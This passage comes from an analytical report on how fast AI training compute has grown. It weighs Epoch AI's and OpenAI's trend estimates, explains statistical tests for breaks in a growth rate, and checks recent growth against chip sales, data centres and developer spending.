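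Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to twice as many models over nearly the same dates and got 9.5× a year, so OpenAI's fast rate did not come from an arithmetic error. But both fits relied on high estimates for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's later list puts that system at only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. Refitting OpenAI's fifteen systems gives about 6.5× a year, using OpenAI's figures for the eleven whose calculations it shows and Epoch AI's for the other four. Because there are so few points, the 90 per cent interval is wide, at roughly 3.5× to 12×, and includes both OpenAI's figure and today's usual estimate of 4× to 5×.

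Growth at first seemed to stall after 2017. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the famous 2012 model. That is only one doubling more than the 300,000-fold increase OpenAI had reported, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced at least seven. Lyzhov, whose work Sevilla and colleagues review, estimated a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, or growth of less than 1.4× a year. OpenAI's window ended with AlphaGo Zero and Lyzhov's comparison started from it, so one very high estimate raised the growth rate of the first period and lowered that of the second, as an outlier does in a rolling plot.

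Sevilla and colleagues proposed that the data contained two trends. In their account, training compute for ordinary models kept growing at about 4× a year, while a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015 with AlphaGo and then grew more slowly, at 2.3× a year. They suggested that the slower pace could reflect the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets or unpublished models, but said it might also be noise. Sixteen models over six years are not many, and high estimates for the AlphaGo systems at the start flatten the fitted line, so 2.3× was probably too low and would have predicted later growth poorly.

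In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, the choice of sample affected estimated growth even more before June 2020 than over the whole record. In that earlier period, training compute grew 6.9× a year for the ten largest models and 3.2× a year for notable models, a difference that would compound to a factor of about 2,000 over ten years.

The later growth rates are almost equal, at 4.2× for frontier models and 4.4× for notable models, but the evidence that frontier growth slowed is much stronger than the evidence that growth among notable models sped up. Based on standard errors derived from the published intervals, the frontier slowdown is nearly four times the standard error of the difference. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two periods overlap from 2018 to mid-2020 and Epoch AI used the data to choose the date when the trend changed. For notable models, the rise from 3.2× to 4.4×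 is about half a standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The fit to the whole period is a stronger hint of faster growth. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, and adding four more years of 3.2× growth could not have raised the estimate that far. Recent notable models lie above the old trend line, but either faster growth or changes in the database could explain this.

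### How language models caught up

In Epoch AI's 2024 study, training compute grew fastest for language models, at 9.5× a year from June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer design. For much of that period, language models were catching up with bigger systems in other fields, so this rate does not measure how fast the largest systems grew.

While the largest language models are catching up with the largest models of any kind, their training compute has to grow faster than the overall record. On Epoch AI's list, the largest language model since the Transformer as of August 2018 was a translation system that had used 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest model of any kind, an image classifier, had used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 18 times as much. GPT-3 took the overall record in May 2020 with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute of the leading language model had therefore grown about 650-fold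 in 21 months, which is the 36-fold rise in the overall record multiplied by the 18-fold gap that language models had closed.

Once the gap closes, the only remaining growth is in the overall record. Every model that has broken the compute record on that list since GPT-3 is a language model, so the two trends are now nearly the same. The record rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.2× a year.

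A fit to the ten largest language models shows the same slowdown. With a single line, Epoch AI found growth of about 10× a year. When it allowed one change of slope, it placed the change around June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021, and found growth of 5.0× a year afterwards. It gives an interval of 3.1× to 7.3× for the later rate, but calls this a 90 per cent interval in the text and an 80 per cent interval in the summary of results. If 80 per cent is correct, a 90 per cent interval would run from roughly 2.8× to 8.2×. Epoch AI accepts that growth of up to 7× a year is consistent with the data.

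About 40 per cent of the 6u(1 − u) weight in the single-line fit falls before the mid-2020 bend. Assuming evenly spaced models, growth before the bend must have been about 28× a year for the fit to average 10× with 5× growth afterwards. A reader could infer little about either rate from the 10× figure alone.

The starting date also affects the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI began with the Transformer because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models. This excludes, among others, Google's 2016 translation system GNMT, which the later list puts at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 900 times the original Transformer. OpenAI's estimate for GNMT is nearly the same but includes a guessed 32-fold adjustment for extra training data, so the true figure may be a good deal lower. Even so, a fit that begins just after GNMT has an unusually low starting point. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted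 language models from 2009 to 2022, they got 5.7× a year.

Extending the full language-model fit of 9.5× per year for five years from 2024 gives 77,000-fold growth in compute. The slope since mid-2020 gives about 3,100-fold growth, some 25 times less.

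## Testing whether the growth rate of training compute changed

A trend line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. Analysts use a break test to check whether the bend improves the fit by more than noise usually would.

### Four ways to describe the record

Let C be a model's training compute, t its release date in years and T the date of a possible break.

- **One exponential:** log10(C) = a + b·t
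- **Kink:** log10(C) = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T)
- **Jump with a new slope:** log10(C) = a + b·t before T, and a + b·t + J + d·(t − T) from T onwards
- **Hyperbolic growth:** log10(C) = a − k·log10(t₀ − t)

In the kinked version, the slope is b before T and b + d after it. If b is 0.84 and d is −0.22, growth falls from 6.9× to 4.2× a year. The jump version also includes J, a one-time shift in level. If J is −1, the trend line drops tenfold at T and then continues at its new slope.

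A kink at T forces the second line to start where the first one ends. If a few very large models came out just before T, they pull up the end of the first line, so the second line starts too high and comes out too flat. Allowing a jump at T removes that constraint but adds a parameter, and with enough freedom in the fit, one can fit a jump to almost any scatter of points.

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Compute multiplies by 2^k each time the remaining time to t₀ halves, and the formula reaches infinity at t₀. Nobody expects compute to become infinite, but the curve is a convenient way to model growth that speeds up smoothly, without a break date.

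### A date fixed in advance and a date found by searching

The classic test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, is for a break date chosen before looking at the data. The analyst fits one line to all n models and adds up the squared residuals (SSE₀), then fits separate lines before and after T and adds up theirs (SSE₁). The test statistic is

F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/k] / [SSE₁/(n − m)]

Here k is the number of parameters that may change at the break (two, the level and the slope) and m is the total number of parameters in the two-line version (four). Suppose splitting 40 models at T reduces the sum of squared residuals from 20 to 16. Then F = (4/2)/(16/36) = 4.5. If growth had never changed, F would exceed 3.3 only one time in twenty, so 4.5 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

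That threshold is wrong if the analyst tried many dates and kept the one with the largest F. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so each extra date raises the false alarm rate by less, but the increase is still large. Choosing T by eye from a chart has the same problem, because it is also a search over many dates.

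In 1993 Donald Andrews derived the distribution of the largest F statistic across possible break dates when there is no break. For two parameters, with the first and last 15 per cent of the data excluded as possible break dates, the 5 per cent threshold rises to about 5.9, so the F of 4.5 is no longer significant. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. A simple version is to test the whole record, split it at any break found, and test each part again.

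Even the stricter thresholds can be too lenient in small samples. In his forecasting lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a model of US economic growth with seven parameters. His statistic is 27, just above Andrews's 1 per cent threshold of 26.7 (the threshold for a date fixed in advance would be 18.5). When he simulates the threshold for his actual data instead, the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.106, which is no longer significant. Andrews's theory also assumes that the distribution of the regressors stays the same over time, which isn't true when the regressor is calendar time.

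Simulation is therefore the safer choice for short records of AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, provide a recent example with 17 frontier models:

1. They fitted a single line, then two separate lines at every release date with at least three models on each side, and kept the largest F.
2. They built 3,000 artificial series with no break, by adding randomly drawn residuals to the single line.
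3. They repeated the whole search on each artificial series and counted how often its largest F matched or beat the real one.

The largest F for the benchmark's measure of compute saved was 26.5, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial series without a break had an F that large. The largest F for final scores was 7.2. This is nearly twice the threshold of about 3.8 for a break date fixed in advance, but 12 per cent of the artificial series without a break had an F at least as large. Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend line for the final scores.

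These tests also react to gradual change. If growth slows a little every year for a decade, two straight lines fit better than one, and the search returns a break date even though growth didn't change abruptly then.

### BIC, cross-validation and the bootstrap share

Epoch AI's 2024 study compares the four descriptions mainly by three other measures. The first is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a charge for complexity to a measure of misfit. With bell-shaped scatter it is, up to a constant,

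BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln(n)

where p is the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter costs 5.8 points, so it has to cut the squared residuals by about 1.7 per cent to earn its place. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats a gap below 2 points as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong.

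In cross-validation, the analyst splits the models into ten groups, fits the trend to nine, uses it to predict the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. If a bend in the trend only fits noise, the trend should predict the held-out models badly.

The bootstrap share is the percentage of resampled datasets in which the more complex trend has the lower BIC. A share of 100 per cent means the result doesn't depend on a few AI models. The share is not the probability that growth changed, because a bend that arose by chance in the original dataset would also appear in most resamples.

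### What Epoch AI found in 2024

The table gives Epoch AI's results for 2010 to May 2024. A negative BIC gap means the trend scored better than a single exponential.

| Sample | Trend | BIC gap | Bootstrap share | Growth per year after the break | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | kink | +6.2 | 42% | 5.6× (3.9× to over 100,000×) | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Notable | jump | +9.5 | 46% | 4.6× (2.4× to over 100 million×) | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |
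| Notable | hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | – | – |
| Top 10 | kink | −37.9 | 100% | 3.3× (2.8× to 4.1×) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
| Top 10 | jump | −44.2 | 100% | 4.4× (3.7× to 5.3×) | June 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
| Top 10 | hyperbolic | +36.7 | 0% | – | – |
| Top 10 without two AlphaGo systems | kink | −20.9 | 100% | 4.2× (3.6× to 4.9×) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
| Top 10 without two AlphaGo systems | jump | −19.2 | 100% | 4.8× (3.8× to 6.0×) | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014 to June 2020) |
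| Top 10 without two AlphaGo systems | hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0% | – | – |

Epoch AI's labels conflict here too: its tables call the intervals 90 per cent, and the text introducing them 80 per cent.

For notable models, no alternative is robustly better than a single exponential. The four fits have nearly equal cross-validated squared errors, between 3.24 and 3.28. The break date could fall almost anywhere in a decade. The implausibly high upper limits on growth come from resamples that put the break in late 2023, where the second line is fitted to a small cluster of models released within months of each other.

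The single line's 6.2-point lead on BIC isn't evidence of steady growth. Epoch AI also reports a chi-squared test in which the kink in notable models has a p-value of about 0.01, which many researchers would call significant. The p-value and the BIC gap are consistent only if Epoch AI counted three extra parameters for the kink, one more than the formula above contains. There is a case for counting the additional one, since a date found by searching has more freedom than an ordinary parameter. But with two extra parameters, the single line would lead by only 0.4 points, which is effectively a tie. Epoch AI concludes that it can't rule out an acceleration.

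The top-ten result is much stronger. Both the kink and the jump beat a single line in every resample, and when Epoch AI varied N from 5 to 20, the jump came out ahead in every resample at every N. Searching for the best-fitting date can't explain this. Without the AlphaGo systems, the published figures imply about 95 models and an F of about 40 for the kink, compared with the 1 per cent threshold of 12.2 that Hansen quotes for one parameter changing at an unknown date. Even if shared budgets within companies halved the effective number of models, F would still be near 20.

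Hyperbolic growth scores poorly here because its growth rate can only increase. But the size of its deficit is a little odd, since a hyperbola with t₀ far in the future is almost a straight line and should score worse only by the penalty for one extra parameter. Limits in the fitting procedure probably explain some of the deficit.

The kink improves prediction much less than its BIC suggests. Without the AlphaGo systems, it cuts the squared error by roughly 30 per cent on the models used in the fit. In cross-validation, the error falls by only 4 per cent, from 0.53 to 0.51, so a typical miss shrinks from a factor of 5.3 to 5.2. The jump has a cross-validation error of 0.54, slightly worse than having no break. Epoch AI may have held out consecutive models instead of random ones, which could explain these results because predicting the earliest and latest groups would then require extrapolation.

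The Google DeepMind fits show why BIC alone is not a reliable guide. A kink improves BIC over a single line by 26 points and a jump improves it by 34, and both beat the single line in every resample. But both predict held-out models worse than the single line does, and they disagree on the later growth rate, which is 3.5× with a kink and 5.2× with a jump. Epoch AI kept the single line for Google DeepMind.

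### What the AlphaGo systems do to the slowdown

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are DeepMind systems that learned to play Go through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. Epoch AI excludes them from its preferred estimate because they are not typical of modern machine learning and because they distort the measured growth rate before and after their release, as AlphaGo Zero did in the older estimates.

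That is a reasonable choice, but Epoch AI made it knowing how the two systems affected the fit, so both versions are worth comparing. The break appears in both, although the BIC gap for the kink shrinks from 38 points to 21. The growth rate after the break changes more, from 4.2× a year without the two systems to 3.3× with them, according to Epoch AI's text.

The 3.3× estimate of later growth is uncertain because it depends on the kink model. When the sample includes the two AlphaGo systems, the jump model performs better, with a BIC about 6 points lower and a smaller cross-validation error (0.60 against 0.63), and it estimates later growth at 4.4×. The kink model's second line is too flat because it has to start where the first line ends, and the two systems pull that point up.

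Without the AlphaGo systems, the BIC scores of the kink and jump versions differ by only 1.7 points, too little to choose between them. One gives growth of 4.2× a year and the other 4.8×. Part of the change in the jump version is a shift in level, and Epoch AI doesn't publish the slope before the jump, so it is hard to know how much the growth rate fell in that version. All four estimates come from the same study and nearly the same AI models, but over five years they range from about 410-fold to 2,600-fold growth.

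### Why the change is clearer than its date, size or cause

Lohn had found a slowdown a few months earlier. He kept only AI models that used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder, and a kinked line fit them better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. Using a related criterion, he estimated a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better. This estimate comes from comparing two fits to the same data, assuming that the compute estimates are accurate and the AI models are independent, so it isn't the chance that the slowdown is unreal.

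Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so his result is weaker confirmation than one from a new dataset would be. His inclusion rule is also more sensitive to outliers, because one extreme record raises the threshold for every later model. Still, two different rules led to the same conclusion. Compute growth for top language models also slowed around 2020, largely because they had finished catching up with other fields.

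The date of the break is much less certain. *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) describes the usual method, which is to pick the date that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. When several dates fit almost equally well, small changes in the data affect which one is picked. For the top ten without AlphaGo, the estimated date ranges over almost three years with a kink and almost six with a jump. Even in the TasteVal data, where the break was very clear, the estimated date fell on the same model release in only 48 per cent of resamples.

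The confidence interval for a break date can also depend heavily on the method. For a possible break in US growth around the end of 1980, Hansen gets a 90 per cent interval of 1979 to 1982 with one standard technique and 1981 to 2011 with another. He interprets the shallow minimum in his plot as a sign that the break is weak or absent.

The compute slowdown has at least three possible explanations. One explanation, from Epoch AI, suggests that developers before 2018 were running experiments that were small for the available hardware, so they could scale up quickly on modest clusters, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI says it isn't confident in this account.

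Lohn thinks diminishing returns had begun to discourage developers. He points to the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which grew from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000. But compute growth can't be judged from those gaps without knowing how much compute increased with each model. The compute used in the largest known training run also grew about 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which doesn't suggest that developers lost interest. Cost could have slowed growth without stopping it. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that staying on the old trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

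A third explanation is that the mix of models changed and no single trend slowed. Sevilla and colleagues favoured splitting models into ordinary and large-scale groups, partly because they thought a sharp change in funding explained the large ones. If so, a line fitted through both groups bends when the mix changes, even if compute grows steadily within each group. A break test can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict a bend in roughly the same place.

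### How often break detection goes wrong

No one seems to have published how often tests for a change in the growth rate of training compute give false alarms. The closest experiment is on capability scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then used artificial data to test whether they could detect a sudden acceleration.

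They simulated capabilities that rose linearly until a chosen date and faster afterward, then converted them into benchmark scores with added noise. They re-estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line whose slope changed once, at an unknown date. They counted it as an acceleration if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the test detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

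On artificial data with no acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a real doubling by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If a doubling happens in one period out of ten and the method detects every one, only 23 per cent of alarms are real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

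The rates don't apply directly to compute. The simulations assumed 40 to 120 models a year, whereas the top-ten compute list gained about seven. The simulated change was also larger. Doubling the slope on a logarithmic scale would raise compute growth from 4.5× to about 20× a year, while a fall from 6.9× to 4.2× reduces the slope by only a quarter and would be practically impossible to detect within months.

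On real capability data, the same method placed a break in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. The method's high false-alarm rate would make this weak evidence by itself, but other measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI finds a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index in April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration that October in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organization METR. The index is a version of the same method, so only METR's measure is a reasonably separate check.

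The size of the acceleration is again less clear. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year in the earlier period and about 15 in the later one, but warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, which affects the earlier slope most. In a later update, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster period to September 2024, when the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. The update gives a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

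Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four capability measures and scored each curve on how well it predicted data released after the fit. Three measures showed a strong acceleration. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. These results don't show that compute growth accelerated in 2024, because changes in training methods can make capabilities improve faster even if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

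### What an analyst may claim

After a positive test, an analyst can safely say that a trend with a change describes the data better than a single exponential for the chosen models and dates. For the top ten, the analyst can say that the trend changed sometime in the second half of the 2010s, most likely to slower growth. The analyst should report any growth rate after the change with the kink and jump estimates, with and without the outliers, and give the date of the change with its interval. If the analyst found that date by searching, the p-value must account for the search. Identifying the cause requires separate evidence, such as records of hardware or spending.

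A test that finds no change is evidence only against changes large enough for it to detect reliably. In the earlier hypothetical example with two four-year windows, an estimated change in growth by a factor of 1.8 is barely significant at the 90 per cent level, so the test would detect a true change of that size about half the time. For the test to detect a change 80 per cent of the time, growth would have to change by a factor of about 2.4, for example from 4.5× to 11× a year. Growth could therefore have risen to 7× or 8× without the test detecting it. Simulating changes of several sizes with the real release dates shows how large a change must be for the test to detect it reliably in an actual sample.

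Even a test with high power overall can easily miss a recent change in growth because, as Hansen notes, the standard tests have little power near the end of the record, the part that matters most for forecasting. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a break, and its data contain about seven top-ten models a year, so it could not have detected a change in roughly the last year and a half of the record.

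## Checking recent compute growth against hardware, spending and training time

Leading developers now disclose so little about their training runs that nobody can fit a trustworthy trend to data from 2026, the part of the record that matters most to a forecast. Chip sales, data centres and spending are harder to hide, so an analyst can use them to check whether developers could have sustained growth of 5× a year and whether they could continue to.

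### What is missing since 2025

The largest training run with a published estimate still seems to be Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it as the largest in a summary that links to data from July 2026, though parts of that summary are older. If the largest run grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Developers disclose little about their training runs, so the lack of a published estimate that large doesn't show that growth stopped.

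The headline rate of 5× a year probably covers little of 2026 either. In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI puts total growth in the top-five trend since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Growth of 5× a year would reach that total in 5.7 years, so a trend starting in January 2020 would end in autumn 2025.

Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. This departure from the trend is one of the last things known about closed models. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, the main run on a large body of text.

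OpenAI didn't have enough spare chips for a run of that size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that it had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that the run would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). Researchers had found that post-training a model to reason gave comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

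GPT-5's lower figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training productively. Checking that prediction requires an estimate of GPT-6's training compute.

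The case also shows a weakness of top-ten samples. They exclude any leading model that uses too little compute to rank, so the fitted slope can stay at 5× a year even when the training compute of the most capable models falls below that trend.

### The four factors

Four factors determine the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

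An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 100,000 of them at 35 per cent utilization perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, utilization and training time, so multiplying the yearly growth factors of these four quantities gives the yearly growth factor of compute.

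Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of three factors, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its bootstrap estimates, and the shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | about 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | about 40% |
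| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | about 33% |
| Product of the three, for models with all three recorded | 4.27× | 3.58× to 4.93× | – |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74× to 4.62× | – |

Multiplying the three rates gives only 3.6×, because different models are missing different figures. The product for models with complete data comes much closer to the direct estimate. The two would agree to some extent anyway, because Epoch AI calculated the compute for some models from their chips and training time.

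The breakdown changes little when the sample includes the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10. Extra chips account for 48 per cent of growth among the top 5, compared with 40 per cent among the top 10. The starting year matters more for chip speed, which grew 1.6× a year when measured from 2017 but 1.4× when measured from 2018.

Only two of the four factors can keep growing for long. Large runs typically already reach 30 to 50 per cent utilization, so even perfect utilization would give a one-time gain of two or three times. Training time also has a limit, though a less obvious one.

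### Why run length cannot keep growing

Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year (90 per cent interval: 1.3× to 1.5×) among 38 language models released after 2020 that ranked in the top five by compute. For a given release date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Beyond some length, a developer gets a better model by that date by starting later with better chips and methods.

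A simple version of the argument reproduces Epoch AI's limit. Suppose the release date is fixed, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of L years starts L years before release, so its effective compute is proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

This is largest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval for this length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, run lengths reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

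Developers could exceed this limit somewhat without losing much. In the formula, a 12-month run achieves only about 6 per cent less than an 8.6-month one, so run lengths could keep growing for another year. An 18-month run would achieve about 30 per cent less. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, with some engineering effort.

The limit also depends on the efficiency trend, which is much less certain than the compute trend. If efficiency grew 10× a year, as Ho's best guess has it, the optimal run length would be only 4.6 months, and run lengths on Epoch AI's trend would have passed it in mid-2025. However, Ho's figure counts gains from all stages of training, and some of those don't have to be fixed before the main run starts.

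Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year falls to about 3.6× a year unless another factor speeds up. After five years, training compute would be lower by a factor of 5.4 than if growth had stayed at 5×. Developers could close this gap by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

### What chips, buildings and budgets show

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
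|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all Nvidia AI chips | since 2019 | 2.3× |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of all AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× |
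| OpenAI's total computing power | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | to 2026, start not given | 3× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | 4× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× |

None of the rates since 2024 for chips or buildings reaches 5× a year, but training compute can grow faster than hardware because longer runs and better utilization also raise it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the most useful comparison because it covers nearly the same period as Epoch AI's decomposition. In the leading systems, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so total performance grew about 2.5×. Multiplying that by 1.53× for training time and 1.1× for utilization gives 4.2×, almost exactly the measured growth in training compute since 2018. The match is a little lucky, since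 the largest systems don't always train the largest models.

The series for all chips differ mainly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3× a year since 2022 is for the total stock and still reflects the 2023 surge in sales, while its 2.3× estimate for Nvidia starts three years earlier. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the total stock will also approach 2.5×. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, from November 2026, already reports in a one-line result that compute capacity grew 2.6× over a year. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that slowdown statistically insignificant and suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

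The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI fitted that trend to only ten observations, and when it added random errors to the data, the growth estimates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. The current record-holder is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 35 per cent utilization, the site could perform 4.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That is almost exactly what a training run would need by November 2026 if compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4. The trend is still physically possible, but only if a developer uses the entire largest known site for one run for over three months. Colossus 2 also has other users, including Anthropic.

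Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is growth of about 2.2× a year from November 2026. However, a training run can use more compute than the largest building holds. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because it needed more compute than one had.

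Spending figures are the most recent evidence. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that growth reflects Anthropic catching up with the leader, as language models were catching up before 2020, so it overstates how fast the leader's spending is growing. Rising prices also inflate spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026.

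Estimating OpenAI's computing power from its power capacity avoids the price problem. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 4× a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is too wide to give a useful growth rate.

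### Why 3.5 × 1.49 is weak confirmation

Compute growth should equal growth in spending per training run multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard gives growth rates of 3.5× a year for training costs and 1.49× a year for chip performance per dollar. Their product is 5.2× a year, close to the fitted 5×.

The agreement depends heavily on the window. The compute trend starts in 2020, the chip figure covers 2023 to 2025, and the dashboard gives no dates for the cost trend. Chip performance per dollar hardly followed a steady trend within its three years. Epoch AI found that it grew by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The same check gives 3.7× a year with the earlier rate, 7× with the later one, and 4.7× with the 1.35× from the run-length study.

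The compute and spending estimates also share data. Researchers usually estimate a run's cost by multiplying its chip-hours by a price, so an error in the chip-hours affects both the cost and the compute. If Epoch AI overestimated the chips behind recent closed models, both trends would be too steep but would still agree.

Total spending and capacity are more independent, but they are poor measures of the largest training run. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, and the first figure includes experiments as well as final training runs. Worldwide, about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025. At 35 per cent utilization, they could have done all of Grok 4's training in about a day. The largest run could therefore grow tenfold or not at all without visibly affecting total capacity.

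### Whether 5× a year can continue

Developers have far more compute than their largest training runs use. A 10^27 FLOP run would use about 18 per cent of the annual output of 500,000 H100-speed chips at 35 per cent utilization, or about 5 per cent of the annual output of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet. The compute shortage that helped keep GPT-5 small had therefore eased considerably within a year, although demand for inference was also growing quickly.

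Developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Money doesn't look like the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Google and the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed much of that debt, but investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee.

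Such growth is harder to sustain over five years. Costs that grow 3.5× a year rise about 525-fold in that time, so a $500 million run becomes a $260 billion one. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Market share also limits growth. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together use 20 per cent of the world's compute. If their compute grows 4× a year while the world total grows 3×, their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years. After that, continued 4× growth would require investment to more than double every year.

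The largest runs already show signs of a pause. In 2025, You told Transformer that he expected no new 10^27 pretraining run until 2027. If the overall record stood at 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2027, it would have only doubled in the 18 months since Grok 4, growing about 1.6× a year. His forecast leaves out post-training, so total training compute could have grown faster.

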